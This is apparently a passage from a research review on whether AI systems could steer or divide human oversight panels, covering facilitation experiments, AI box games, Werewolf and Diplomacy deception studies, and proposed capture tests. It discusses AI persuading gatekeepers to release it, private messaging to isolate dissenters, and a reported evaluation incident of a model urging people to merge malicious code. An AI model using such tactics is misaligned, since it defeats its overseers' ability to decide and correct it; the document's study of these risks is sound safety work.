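In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, 281 groups of five people had ten minutes to choose a host city for a sporting event from three fictional candidates. The task was a hidden profile. Together, all 30 facts made Eldoron the best choice, but the facts that each person received favoured Myloria. The researchers randomly gave each group no help, a single reminder to share information, a human facilitator or a GPT-4o facilitator. The facilitators, who knew nothing about the cities, had to make sure that everyone shared what they knew and keep track of the pros and cons.

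Groups with the AI facilitator mentioned 2.9 more facts than groups without help (p < 0.001), while human facilitators made almost no difference. One likely reason is that the AI addressed a particular member in 68 percent of its messages, compared with 25 percent for the human facilitators. In 61 percent of the AI's groups, every member contributed at least one fact, compared with 39 percent of the groups without help.

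Even so, these groups did not choose better. Eldoron won in 31 percent of the groups without help, 21 percent of those with a reminder, 30 percent of those with a human facilitator and 23 percent of those with the AI. Differences of this size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.42), but the experiment was too small to show that the AI was harmless. There were 70 groups with the AI and 70 without help, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 23 percentage points lower with the AI to about 6 points higher.

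The groups struggled mainly with how to use the facts. If each group with the AI facilitator had counted the good and bad points raised in its discussion, 63 percent would have chosen Eldoron. Instead, facts about Myloria had almost twice as much influence on the choice as facts about Eldoron, perhaps because every member had started out preferring Myloria. The pump panel could fail in the same way. If the reviewers had already settled on approval, mentioning the patients' weights might not change their minds, and an AI that had shaped their first impressions might not need to keep that fact out of the discussion.

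The comparison between human and AI facilitators probably makes the AI look better than it should, because the humans were ordinary participants with brief instructions, not professionals. The researchers chose not to prompt the AI to recommend a city, so that the groups would feel the decision was their own. The results therefore don't show how many groups GPT-4o could have persuaded if prompted to do so.

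In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025) had the AI supply arguments itself. In two experiments, with 1,786 and 2,611 people, groups of four or five discussed for ten minutes whether healthcare should use AI. In some groups, a program called ArgumentBot compared the conversation with a list of arguments drawn from a survey of 66 experts. After two, five and eight minutes, it posted a randomly chosen argument that nobody had mentioned. In the smaller experiment, people in groups with the bot raised 16.2 different arguments on average, compared with 14.7 in groups without it.

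The larger experiment also varied how the bot introduced itself. Groups raised an average of 15.4 arguments without the bot, 17.4 when it was called "Alex (Moderator)" and 16.6 when it was called "Alex (AI Moderator)". In the main analysis, which counted each participant's arguments, the AI label made no significant difference (p = 0.57). The bot's role seems to have mattered more, since in both experiments the bot without the AI label had a significantly larger effect as a moderator than as an ordinary participant. Telling reviewers that their adviser is an AI might therefore do little to limit its influence on what they discuss, particularly if it also moderates the discussion.

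It is harder to say whether the bot made people think of anything new. Participants may have just repeated its suggestions, which would still count as arguments they had raised. With three suggestions per discussion, repetition alone could easily explain an increase of one or two arguments. The groups also had no decision to make, so the experiments can't show whether the extra arguments would have changed one.

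In the larger experiment, participants felt that people had less opportunity to contribute when the bot was present, although the balance of comments had not changed. In the charity studies, people felt more included with an AI facilitator, but participation stayed about as unequal as before. A panel test should therefore count each member's comments, because the members' impressions could be wrong in either direction.

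### AI systems as members of the group

In two further studies, the AI was a member of the group. The study by Yan and colleagues comes closest to testing whether an AI can divide a group. Teams of three ranked survival equipment, discussed a dilemma about self-driving cars or invented a film plot. Participants had limited success in spotting their undisclosed AI teammates. Contrarian AIs lowered psychological safety and the quality of discussion, while supportive ones improved the discussion and left psychological safety unchanged.

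These results are weak evidence about whether an AI can turn people against one another. According to the published participant counts, 266 of the 905 people worked alone with two AI systems, so they had no human colleague to distrust. Another 361 worked in teams of two people and one AI, but the safety questionnaire covered both teammates together. Participants also gave their final answers individually, so there was no joint decision for the AI to capture or obstruct.

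The contrarian AI was also fairly mild. It was instructed to challenge ideas constructively, and it posted all its messages in a chat the whole team could read. The drop in psychological safety therefore came from open disagreement in a ten-minute conversation. An AI that tried to divide the team might do more harm, though it might also be easier to detect. A test of division could reuse most of this design if every team had at least three people and members answered questions about each colleague separately.

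The number of AI members may matter as well as their behaviour. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* describes an experiment in which each group had 24 members, some of them AI agents running on one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Over 40 rounds, randomly paired members each wrote a sentence describing the same abstract shape, and they earned more if their two sentences were similar. The researchers then measured the average similarity of the final descriptions across all possible pairs of members in each group.

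| AI members out of 24 | Average similarity at the end | Change from the all-human group | Pairs with one person and one AI | Pairs with two AIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.695 | – | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.751 | +8.0% | 23% | 1% |
| 8 | 0.534 | −23.1% | 46% | 10% |
| 12 | 0.594 | −14.5% | 52% | 24% |
| 18 | 0.725 | +4.3% | 39% | 55% |

A few AI members seemed to help a group find common wording. When AI held a third or a half of the seats, it disrupted that agreement, and when it held three quarters, the group agreed again, but on the AI's wording. The group with three AI members settled on words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while the group with 18 used words such as "triangle" and "square". The people in the group with 18 had moved towards its final description, but they agreed with it less than the people in the group with three agreed with theirs. This resembles the compliance seen in some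 jurors.

The evidence for this pattern is weaker than the p-values suggest, because each condition seems to have had only one group. Two more groups with eight agents on the same model give some support for the dip at eight AI members. In one, agents told to imitate their partners produced a score that didn't differ significantly from the original group's. In the other, agents told to keep their own wording produced a score 9.6 percent lower. A group with eight agents on a weaker model reached 0.725. The researchers attribute this to the weaker model's less consistent wording, but it could also be a peculiarity of that group.

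Another problem is that the average includes pairs of AI agents, which all ran on the same model and described the shape in similar ways from the start. With 18 agents, more than half of all pairs consisted of two agents, so the average could have been high even if the six people had ignored the agents. Pairs of one person and one agent were most common in the groups with eight and twelve agents, where the average was lowest. The changing mix of pairs could therefore explain part of both the dip and the recovery.

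In groups with eight or more agents, people moved further towards the agents' initial descriptions than the agents moved towards theirs, which is separate evidence that people adapted to the AI. The agents had no goal beyond matching their partners, but their shared starting point and consistent wording gave them influence. Several copies of one model on a panel could have a similar advantage without any plan to steer the panel. However, the shape had no correct description, so people lost nothing by adopting the AI's words. Reviewers who expected to be held responsible for a dosing error would have more reason to resist.

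In a questionnaire after the game, participants in groups with up to 12 agents were less willing to adopt a description if they thought an AI had written it. The group with 18 agents showed no such reluctance, but it included only six people. ArgumentBot's label had no detectable effect of this kind, perhaps because the bot only asked people to consider an idea.

### What remains untested

| Study | People per group | What the AI was trying to do | Joint decision |
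|---|---|---|---|
| Musaffar and colleagues | 3 | Lower the team's score | None |
| Parisi and colleagues | 3 | Help the group agree | None, but the members' splits determined real donations |
| *Bringing Everyone to the Table* | 5 | Get everyone to share facts | Choice of a city |
| Vuk and colleagues | 4 or 5 | Add missing arguments | None |
| Yan and colleagues | 1 to 3 | Be a supportive or contrarian teammate | None |
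| *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* | 6 to 24 | Match its partner's description | None |

No study combined an AI that had a target position with a panel that had to reach one decision. The AI designed to do harm couldn't argue for its answers, and the AI in the groups that chose a city didn't recommend one. We therefore don't know how often an AI that argues for a conclusion would capture a human panel, or what difference a majority or unanimity rule would make.

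Private influence is almost as unexplored. Except in the shape game, where pairs exchanged single sentences, every AI addressed the whole group, so the studies can't show whether an AI could isolate a dissenter by talking to her colleagues before the meeting. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* proposes letting future facilitators send private messages, which they could use to give feedback or bring individual members into line with the group, but such messages would also be useful to an AI trying to steer the group.

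Apart from the trivia and shape games, which ran for many rounds, the discussions also lasted only five or ten minutes, and no study followed a group over weeks. The models the researchers named, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, date from 2024 and 2025, and more capable ones have since replaced them. A small or absent effect in these experiments is therefore weak evidence that a current model would also have little influence.

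A first capture test could reuse the host-city experiment, whose software and transcripts are public. Some groups would get an honest AI facilitator, and others would get one that steers them toward a target city. Both facilitators would know all 30 facts. Cragnio, the third city, would be a better target than Myloria, which every participant starts out with reasons to prefer. Cragnio is the worst choice when all the facts are known, so fewer groups should choose it without encouragement. If 10 percent of honestly advised groups chose Cragnio, 70 groups in each arm would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to about 28 percent among the steered groups. Opening a private channel in half of the steered groups would add a first test of division.

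## What can AI box games show?

In AI box games, the persuader argues for a fixed target position, unlike in the six studies of human groups. However, a person plays the AI, and only one judge decides. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, started these games in 2002. People had told him that a dangerous AI would be safe if its only contact with the world were a text conversation with its makers, who could refuse to release it. He replied that an AI much more intelligent than people would persuade its makers to release it. No such AI existed, so he offered to play the part.

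### The rules

One player plays the AI, and the other plays the gatekeeper, who decides whether to release it. They exchange text messages for at least two hours. The AI player may lie, but may not offer the gatekeeper anything of value outside the game. A release counts only if the gatekeeper grants it knowingly and voluntarily. The gatekeeper has to keep engaging with the AI, but can refuse for any reason or none, and can drop out of character. Unless both players agree otherwise, they never reveal what they wrote.

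Yudkowsky wrote these rules after the first two games, for which the players had agreed only on secrecy and the two-hour minimum. He says he followed the AI player's restrictions in both games.

Some less prominent rules make the results harder to interpret. The AI player decides the outcome of any test of the AI, so if the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can declare that the AI has supplied one. This leaves the gatekeeper with no independent evidence about whether the AI is safe. The game can also run past the agreed time as long as the gatekeeper keeps talking, which gives a losing AI player a reason to prolong it.

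### The record

Yudkowsky won both games in 2002, although he had promised the gatekeepers $10 and $20 if they held out. In a later essay, *Shut up and do the impossible!*, he writes that people then began offering him thousands of dollars to play. He won the first of three such games and lost the next two. He then stopped because he didn't like the person he became when he started to lose.

The other long record belongs to Tuxedage, a pseudonymous player who lost as the AI in January 2013. *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* reports two wins that September, one as gatekeeper and one as the AI. Within weeks, Tuxedage lost twice more as the AI, and then won twice, for a total of three wins and three losses in that role.

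Reports of more recent games are scattered. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, from around 2024, describes a four-hour game against a housemate called Ra. In *Gatekeeper Victory AI Box Reflection*, the AI player gave up.

| AI player | Games | AI wins | Money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2002 | 2 | 2 | $10 and $20 to the gatekeeper for holding out |
| Yudkowsky, later games | 3 | 1 | Thousands of dollars |
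| Tuxedage, January 2013 | 1 | 0 | Not stated |
| Tuxedage, September 2013 | 1 | 1 | $20 to play, $40 more for a release |
| Tuxedage, September 2013 | 2 | 0 | $300 to play, $450 more for a release |
| Tuxedage, later games | 2 | 2 | Not stated |
| Ra, around 2024 | 1 | 1 | None |
| Player in *Gatekeeper Victory AI Box Reflection* | 1 | 0 | None |

### Why the record is not a success rate

Yudkowsky won three games out of five, or 60 percent. A 95 percent confidence interval for his underlying success rate contains every rate p that satisfies

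|0.6 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/5),

which runs from about 23 to 88 percent. He would need to play more than 90 games to narrow this to 10 points either way.

Even that wide interval accounts only for chance, not for how the five gatekeepers were chosen, and they were not a random sample of any population. At the time of the first games, Yudkowsky's policy was to play only against people who wanted to contain an AI in this way and who said they could not imagine how it might persuade them. The people who later offered him thousands of dollars seemed to him merely curious. Tuxedage chose the gatekeepers for the two $300 games by accepting the highest bids.

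Nobody knows how many games have gone unreported. In the comments on the game against Ra, one reader who had won as gatekeeper wondered whether people fail to report wins they consider predictable, and another described an easy win from about 2015. Some AI wins may also be unreported, since Tuxedage had heard talk of such games. An AI player can also keep playing new opponents until one loses. The gatekeeper in *Gatekeeper Victory AI Box Reflection* guessed that the AI player's approach would work on 15 percent of the forum's members. If that were right, someone who used it against seven of them would have a 68 percent chance of winning at least once, and might report only the wins.

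Summaries often omit these qualifications. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, says Yudkowsky was "often able to convince the gatekeepers". *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* says the AI player seems to win about half the time. Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

The amount of money at stake may strongly affect who wins. Among the games in the table with known stakes, the AI player won four of the five with little or no money at stake, and one of the five with hundreds or thousands of dollars at stake. A split at least this uneven would arise by chance about one time in five, and the two sets of gatekeepers differed in other ways. But the pattern could be real, because money changes a gatekeeper's motives. Releasing a fictional AI harms nobody, so a gatekeeper with no money at stake can give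 in for the sake of the story, or because a loss might persuade readers to take AI risk seriously. A gatekeeper with a lot of money at stake has a reason to refuse even if release would be right within the story. Neither gatekeeper has the motives of someone guarding a real system.

The games also lack a control. No gatekeepers faced an AI player who described the AI's safety honestly and left the decision to them, so there is no baseline for calculating excess capture. This is a particular problem because the rules let the AI player invent evidence. If the AI player declares that the AI's makers have proved it safe, releasing it could be sensible, and the gatekeeper would have reasoned correctly from false premises that the rules don't allow them to dispute. Alexei, the gatekeeper in one of Tuxedage's $300 games, worried about this and got the rule reversed so that he could decide the facts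 himself. That made the game harder for the AI player, but the two still had no shared evidence.

### What a win does show

A win by the AI player shows that someone who was confident of refusing, and needed only to keep saying no, gave in to another person's text messages within a few hours. The gatekeeper who played Ra had at first dismissed the game as pointless, believing that losing was impossible. This is a good reason not to treat an overseer's confidence as evidence that they are hard to persuade.

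Forecasts from Tuxedage's two $300 games show that players on both sides judge their chances badly. Alexei gave Tuxedage a 2 percent chance of winning, and the other gatekeeper gave less than 1 percent. Tuxedage's forecasts were 90 and 85 percent. Both gatekeepers won, yet afterwards they put Tuxedage's chances against an average person at 80 and 90 percent. They had felt close to losing, but a gatekeeper can feel that way and still not give in, and two games can't show whether the new estimates were more accurate than the old ones.

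A gatekeeper may also release the AI without a lasting change of belief. SoundLogic, the gatekeeper who released Tuxedage in September 2013, later wrote in the comments that after some thought they no longer stood by the decision. They described a phase that lasted quite a while, rather than a momentary lapse. A temporary change of mind is enough when a decision takes effect at once, but an oversight panel that had to confirm its vote a week later might escape this kind of influence.

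All this assumes that the reports are true, which secrecy makes hard to check. Third parties did read the logs of two of Tuxedage's games, one win and one loss, and confirmed that the players had followed the rules. Yudkowsky's reason for secrecy was that readers of a log would tell themselves that they would have resisted. Players have other reasons too. For example, the gatekeeper who lost to Ra says that the conversation would have been different if either of them had expected it to be published.

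### Is a human win a lower bound?

Defenders of the game reply that its weaknesses mostly put the AI player at a disadvantage. The person playing the AI has ordinary intelligence, has only a few hours and can escape only by persuading the gatekeeper. They argue that if people sometimes win under these handicaps, a more capable AI should win at least as often. The gatekeeper who lost to Ra makes a more modest version of this argument, calling the wins "at least weak evidence" about a superintelligent AI.

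The reasoning is sound if the rules stay the same and the AI can do everything that the human playing the AI can do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four preregistered experiments that randomly assigned listeners to a text conversation with a human persuader or an AI, without telling them which they had. The AI was more persuasive than the experts, which makes it more plausible that a current model could match a human in that role. But the listeners had not set out to refuse, as gatekeepers do. Ra also knew the gatekeeper well from living in the same home, and a model would have that advantage only if someone gave it the gatekeeper's personal history.

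Real overseers can end a conversation, check a claim or ask a colleague, all defences that the game forbids or makes useless. But they might also have to resist for months instead of an afternoon. *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* expresses doubt that Yudkowsky could talk his way out of a real prison in a few hours. The comparison is imperfect, because the game's gatekeeper has the right to grant a release and most prison guards don't. Still, it shows why a success rate from the game can't be treated as a minimum for real institutions.

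The argument also works in only one direction. No number of gatekeeper victories would show that a confinement scheme is safe, because a more capable system might have won where a human playing the AI lost.

In 2002 a human had to play the AI, but a language model can now play the part itself. No published game appears to have tested one against a human gatekeeper. *AI-Box adversarial training*, a personal blog post, describes two copies of GPT-3, a model from 2020, arguing with each other about release. A real incident came closer to testing a model against human gatekeepers. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) reports that during an evaluation, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to convince people involved in an open-source project to merge malicious code, which they could accept or refuse. According to the paper, researchers have yet to study AI persuasion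 systematically as a threat to human control.

### A game with several gatekeepers

Yudkowsky's standard rules allow only one gatekeeper, who may not consult friends or make the AI address an imaginary committee. Yudkowsky suggested variants for other people to try, including one in which the AI must convince a majority or all of several gatekeepers, and another in which it can talk to each of them secretly.

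No published game appears to have had gatekeepers vote jointly on whether to release the AI. A player called Michaelos describes an informal variant with more than one gatekeeper, none of whom released the AI, but there is no sign that they decided together. *The AI Box Box* proposes a version, apparently never played, in which the person who talks to the AI cannot release it and reports to a committee that must agree unanimously before anything gets out.

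A version suited to measurement could start with five gatekeepers and a case file on a confined AI system, with its test results and a written standard for release. The experimenters would write the files, so neither side could invent facts. The system would meet the standard in half of the files, and the panel would earn a bonus for deciding correctly. A gatekeeper can win the ordinary game by refusing everything, but a panel that did so here would be wrong half the time, so it would have to weigh the evidence.

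A language model would play the AI, and a coin toss would decide whether it argued for release or continued confinement. The toss would be independent of the file, so the AI would argue for the wrong answer in about half of the panels. Experimenters would calculate the excess capture by comparing those panels with others that had the same file and an honest adviser. They should report wrongful releases and wrongful refusals separately.

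The AI would be released only if k of the n gatekeepers agreed, with n set to five and k to one, three or five. In one of Yudkowsky's variants, any gatekeeper can physically release the AI, but only the whole committee is allowed to. An AI that persuades a single member to break this rule has escaped without capturing the committee, so the experimenters would need to count such escapes separately.

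Half of the panels would have private channels to the AI. Yudkowsky's variant lets a gatekeeper lie to the others about a private conversation, which gives members a reason to doubt each other even if the AI says nothing against anyone. The experimenters could check each report against the AI's messages. In some of the remaining panels, only one gatekeeper would talk to the AI and then brief the other four, as in *The AI Box Box*, though without its proposal to impair the members' memories. This would test whether the AI's case still persuades people when a gatekeeper retells it.

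The experimenters would fix the time limit, register every game in advance and publish every result. Yudkowsky recommended announcing games publicly beforehand, which Ra and the gatekeeper did not do. Hal Finney, one of Yudkowsky's readers, suggested that third parties also question the gatekeeper in public before the game, which would put the gatekeeper's initial commitment on record.

Outsiders could check the logs without the logs being made public. A commenter on the game against Ra proposed that a trusted reader answer a few specific questions, such as whether the AI player had bribed the gatekeeper or the gatekeeper had given in to draw attention to AI safety. In the panel version, two reviewers could independently read each log and answer a fixed list of such questions. The experimenters could then publish the answers and how often the reviewers agreed.

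Some panels should face a person with experience playing the AI in AI box games, instead of the model. If the model led panels to clearly fewer wrong decisions than the human players did, the human players' wins would not be a lower bound on that model's ability.

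## What can hidden-role games such as Werewolf show?

AI box games have a single judge, but hidden-role games have a group that votes. A secret minority tries to turn the vote against innocent players, and a language model can play on either side. Experiments with language models often use Werewolf, also known as Mafia.

### One round of Werewolf

In the seven-player version that Zhang, Ye and colleagues used in *The Stackelberg Speaker* (2025), two players are secretly werewolves and know each other. The other five are villagers, who know only their own roles. At night, the werewolves choose a villager to kill. One villager, the seer, can find out whether a player of her choice is a werewolf, and another, the guardian, can protect one player from the attack. In the morning, everyone learns who died. Each survivor speaks once, and then they all vote at the same time on whom to expel. The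 villagers win by expelling both werewolves, and the werewolves win once they make up at least half of the survivors.

The werewolves resemble an AI steering a group of judges because they know something the others don't and want the group to make a wrong decision. They are a minority, so they need villagers' votes to bring about that decision. They also gain when villagers distrust each other, so the game is relevant to division as well as capture.

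In this version, the werewolves attack before the first vote, so usually only six of the seven players remain, two of them werewolves. A random vote then removes a werewolf 33 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent if all seven remain. If groups expelled an innocent player in two thirds of first votes, that would match chance and would not be evidence of skilled deception.

The werewolves' win rate is even easier to misread. If the guardian never saves anyone and every vote is random, the werewolves win 92 percent of games without persuading anyone. To win, the villagers have to expel a werewolf on the first day, which has a probability of 1/3, because otherwise the next night leaves two werewolves and two villagers. On the second day, they have to pick the remaining werewolf out of four players, so they win 1/3 × 1/4, or one game in 12. In 500 games among AI players, Zhang and colleagues'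 agents won between 67 and 84 percent of the time as werewolves, depending on the type of agent. All of these rates are lower than random voting would produce.

### What each score measures

| Measure | What affects it besides persuasion |
|---|---|
| Win rate | The number of werewolves, the night kills and teammates' skill |
| Votes received | The player's role, and how much the player says |
| Innocent players expelled | Chance, and the villagers' own mistakes |
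| How often an outside reader identifies the deceivers | Writing style, length and what each role has to talk about |
| Changes in a listener's plan after a message | Other reasons the listener may have had to change it |

Song, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Survival* that a player can make poor decisions and still win because of strong teammates, and that a werewolf can survive by echoing the villagers while contributing little. They instead took situations from televised human games and tested whether models would choose what a successful player had done. About half of the models scored below 0.50. The test separates a model's judgment from the strength of its teammates, but it measures agreement with an expert, not influence on other players.

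### Playing with people

Zhang and colleagues trained a small language model to rewrite an AI player's speeches. A rewrite earned a higher reward if another language model estimated that it made the next player more likely to give a helpful reply and less likely to give a harmful one. The AI player still chose its own votes and night actions, so comparing its performance with and without rewriting largely separates persuasion from strategy.

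Sixteen volunteers then played five games each, always as the only human among six AI players. Ten had played Werewolf before.

| Player | Votes received per game | Votes from the human player | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agent (ReAct) | 3.21 | 1.58 | 20.7% |
| Simple agent with rewriting | 2.34 | 1.08 | 28.8% |
| Stronger agent (LSPO) | 1.83 | 0.54 | 41.3% |
| Stronger agent with rewriting | 1.58 | 0.39 | 44.1% |
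| Human | 2.06 | – | 40.0% |

Rewriting reduced the votes against both agents, including votes from humans. Training tended to make speeches longer, so length may explain some of the effect. The averages combine games played as a werewolf with games played as a villager, so a lower average doesn't necessarily show better deception.

The results don't show that the best agent outplayed people. The humans won 40 percent of 80 games, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 29 to 51 percent. That interval would probably be wider if it accounted for each volunteer having played five games. Each table had only one human, so AI players cast most of the votes, and the experiment provides little evidence of how well an agent could sway a group of people.

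### Comparing transcripts of AI and human games

*Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026) compared AI and human deception in separate games of Mafia. GPT-4o played every part in 35 games, each with two mafia members among ten players. The 28 human games came from an earlier dataset. Another model, GPT-4 Turbo, read the transcripts without the players' roles and guessed who the two mafia members were after each day of a game. It made 111 guesses about the AI games and 87 about the human ones.

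| Result | AI games | Human games |
|---|---|---|
| Reader named at least one mafia member | 52.3% | 58.6% |
| Random guess would name at least one | 37.8% | 40.3% |
| Reader named both | 8.1% | 12.6% |
| Random guess would name both | 2.2% | 2.6% |

Kao and colleagues conclude that language models deceive better than people in such games, but the evidence is weak. The reader named at least one mafia member 6.3 percentage points less often in AI games than in human games. The standard error of that gap would be about 7 points if every guess were independent, and the real uncertainty is larger because guesses about the same game are not. Human games also had slightly fewer players on average, which made guessing easier and accounts for about 2.5 points of the gap. In the few games that reached a fourth day, the reader did better on the AI games, naming at least one mafia member in seven of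 nine, compared with five of eight human games.

The AI games also contained far more text, about 29,500 words each compared with about 430 in the human games. Kao and colleagues doubt that the extra text overwhelmed the reader, because its guesses improved as games went on. But by the later days the reader had also seen more votes and deaths, which could have improved its guesses even if the long speeches confused it.

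The AI mafia members also only had to blend in with other copies of GPT-4o, and they might stand out among people who write six words at a time. No human judged the AI transcripts, so the study can't show whether the AI would have fooled a human group.

An outside reader may also be recognising a role rather than a lie. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tells of a Lying Machine*, analysed 5,404 speeches from 150 Chinese Werewolf games among 12 models. Given a single speech, five AI judges distinguished ordinary werewolves from ordinary villagers with 60.8 to 70.2 percent accuracy, against 50 percent for guessing. But a simple text classifier also distinguished ordinary villagers from those with special roles, such as the seer, with 89.8 percent accuracy. Ordinary and special villagers are on the same side, so the classifier was probably detecting what each role has to talk about. Cui and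 colleagues did not check whether the speeches were true, and they stress that their results describe the language of a role, not verified lying.

Much of the misleading speech in these games may contain no lies. In Among Us, most players do tasks on a spaceship while secret impostors kill them, and the survivors hold meetings to vote suspects out. Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, ran 1,100 games of Among Us among copies of Llama 3.2, a model from 2024. An AI classifier labelled 91.2 percent of deceptive statements as equivocation, meaning vague or noncommittal language, and only 2.2 percent as falsehoods. Neither kind reliably predicted who won. A panel experiment that looked only for false claims could miss most such deception, but the results don't show that vagueness wins votes.

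### Did Cicero win by persuasion?

Diplomacy has no secret minority, but players negotiate in private, so it can show what an AI does when it can talk to each player separately. Seven players control European powers before the First World War. They make deals, then submit their moves, and they don't have to keep their promises. In 2022, Meta introduced Cicero, which combined a language model with a strategic planner. Cicero scored more than twice the human average in an online league, and press reports said it was good at negotiation and trickery.

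Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tested that claim in 24 new games, each with two to four people and Cicero in the remaining seats. Cicero won 20 of them. To separate persuasion from strategy, the researchers asked people to enter their planned moves before each round of negotiation and took Cicero's plans from its internal records. An attempt at persuasion counted as successful if the recipient made a suggested move that had not been in their plan. People succeeded in 21.1 percent of their attempts on other people, while Cicero succeeded in 10.9 percent.

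Cicero thus won almost every game while persuading people about half as often as they persuaded each other. Another 180 games, in which Cicero played all seven powers, also suggest that its strength lay in strategy. Only three of the seven copies in each game could send messages. Players win by controlling territories called supply centres, and the most useful form of communication gained a copy 0.2 of these, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.5 to 0.9. Playing France instead of Russia gained a copy 2.8 centres.

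Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, gives a somewhat different account in *AI Finds A Way* (2026). He observed that Cicero learned to exploit features of the negotiation phase. Both accounts could be right, since a message can help its sender without changing the recipient's next move. For example, it can discourage an attack the recipient was still considering.

The low persuasion rate may also partly reflect distrust of computers. Wongkamjan and colleagues told players that a computer was taking part, and people could usually identify it by the end of a game. People marked 14.4 percent of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1 percent of messages from other people. Yet Cicero broke promises to people in only 0.76 percent of its messages, about half the rate at which people broke promises to each other. The software used to detect broken promises and persuasion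 made many mistakes, particularly with promises.

### Do groups detect lies better than individuals?

The Diplomacy players were poor at spotting lies. They marked 162 messages from other people as lies, but the senders had meant only five of those as lies. A further question is whether people do better when they can discuss their suspicions.

*Group discussion improves lie detection* (Klein and Epley, 2015) found that groups detect lies modestly better than individuals. People watched video clips of speakers and judged, alone or in groups of three, whether each was lying. Groups detected lies up to 62 percent of the time, while the best average for individuals was 54 percent, according to Scientific American's *Lie Detection Is a Team Sport*. One of the four experiments used Golden Balls, a British game show in which contestants lied for prizes of as much as £100,000, according to Quartz's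 *Research shows how you can tell if someone is lying*. The advantage came from discussion and did not appear when the researchers only combined individual opinions.

Other studies have had mixed results. Hamlin, Bolger and colleagues, in *Structured Groups Make More Accurate Veracity Judgments Than Individuals*, note that Klein and Epley's groups were better than individuals at detecting lies but not at recognising the truth. They also cite a study in which established groups did better on both, and two studies that found no group advantage. Of the latter two studies, one tested pairs and the other used only two speakers, so its result may reflect those speakers' peculiarities.

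In their own experiment, Hamlin and colleagues asked 250 people whether written holiday stories were true. Of these, 200 then saw the judgments and reasons of one to 13 earlier participants and could change their answers. Their accuracy rose from about 65.5 to 68.3 percent. The other 50 saw only a summary of the story, and their accuracy fell from 61.1 to 58.4 percent. The planned comparison was between this control group and people who saw one other opinion, and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051). Larger groups did not do significantly better than smaller ones.

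Even in the better results, groups were wrong about a third of the time or more. The liars in both experiments also took no part in the discussion, whereas a steering AI in a panel's chat could answer each suspicion as it arose, as a werewolf can. Research on deception within groups is still limited, according to *Detecting ulterior motives from verbal cues in group deliberations*. However, reviewers with a test log could check the AI's claims instead of relying on how honest it seems.

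### From the game to a panel

The rules of these games permit lying, and everyone expects it. A model that deceives as a werewolf is playing its assigned role, so the game can measure its ability to deceive but not its propensity to do so. Players who know that someone is lying may also be more suspicious than reviewers who have used the same AI system safely for months, which could make the game understate the AI's influence on a real panel. But Werewolf players have little evidence beyond each other's words and votes, so the game could also overstate that influence. *WOLF* (2025), which tests language models' lying in a simplified Werewolf game, cautions that its results may not fully generalize.

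Only two of the experiments described here put people and AI systems in the same game. One, by Zhang and colleagues, had a single human at each table, and the other used Diplomacy, which has no group vote. Neither could therefore measure how often an AI turns a mostly human group against an innocent person.

A Werewolf experiment could measure this by seating six people with one AI werewolf. The experimenters would randomly choose an innocent player for the AI to get expelled, and everyone else would vote by secret ballot just before and just after the AI spoke. Suppose support for expelling a player rises by 20 points between the two votes when that player is the AI's target, and by 5 points when the target is someone else. The 15-point difference would measure the AI's persuasion, separately from its night kills and its teammates' skill. Giving people a record of the players' movements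 would show how much of that influence remains when they have evidence to check.

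## How do skilled human manipulators compare, and which humans make a fair baseline?

A capture rate from a Werewolf game or a panel test is hard to interpret without knowing how well a skilled person would do at the same task. Panels already deal with salespeople, lobbyists and forceful colleagues. Suppose a steering AI gets the pump software approved by 30 percent of panels, compared with 10 percent for an honest adviser. If a good sales representative also reaches 30 percent, the hospital already faces a similar danger, and its rules for dealing with sales staff may help. If the representative reaches only 12 percent, those rules have never been tested against anyone as effective as the AI.

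A human baseline can't replace the honest-adviser arm, though. Evidence that an AI only matches a person isn't reassuring if that person captures a third of all panels. One AI could also advise every hospital in the country on the same day, which no person could do.

Even amateurs can mislead people. In the quiz experiment by Liu, Salvi and colleagues, members of the public also played the persuader and earned money when they succeeded. When they argued for the wrong answer, quiz takers agreed with them 35.4 percent of the time, about 10 percentage points less often than with Claude. These human persuaders lowered quiz takers' accuracy by 7.8 percentage points, about half as much as Claude did.

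### Debaters and canvassers against AI

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues gave human persuaders a much better chance in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 listeners. In the first three, each listener rated a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. Half of the conversations lasted 14 minutes or more. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

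The human persuaders included ordinary online participants, members of the public who had advanced through a four-round persuasion tournament, competitors from the world debating championships, and canvassers, whose job is to win support or donations in conversation. The experts could earn bonuses of £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Experience and preparation | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | World championship debating, and about five practice conversations | 6.0 points |
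| Coached elite debaters | The same, plus practice against the AI and a review of their own results | 4.1 points |
| Professional canvassers | A median of about 10,000 career conversations, and the issues a week in advance | 5.9 points |
| Professional canvassers, raising money | Work for a firm that had spent seven years fundraising for the same charity | 14.7 pence of a £1 bonus |

The coaching tool also showed debaters what the AI would have written at important moments. Their deficit was about two points smaller with coaching than without it, but the two figures come from different experiments, so the coaching may not explain the whole difference.

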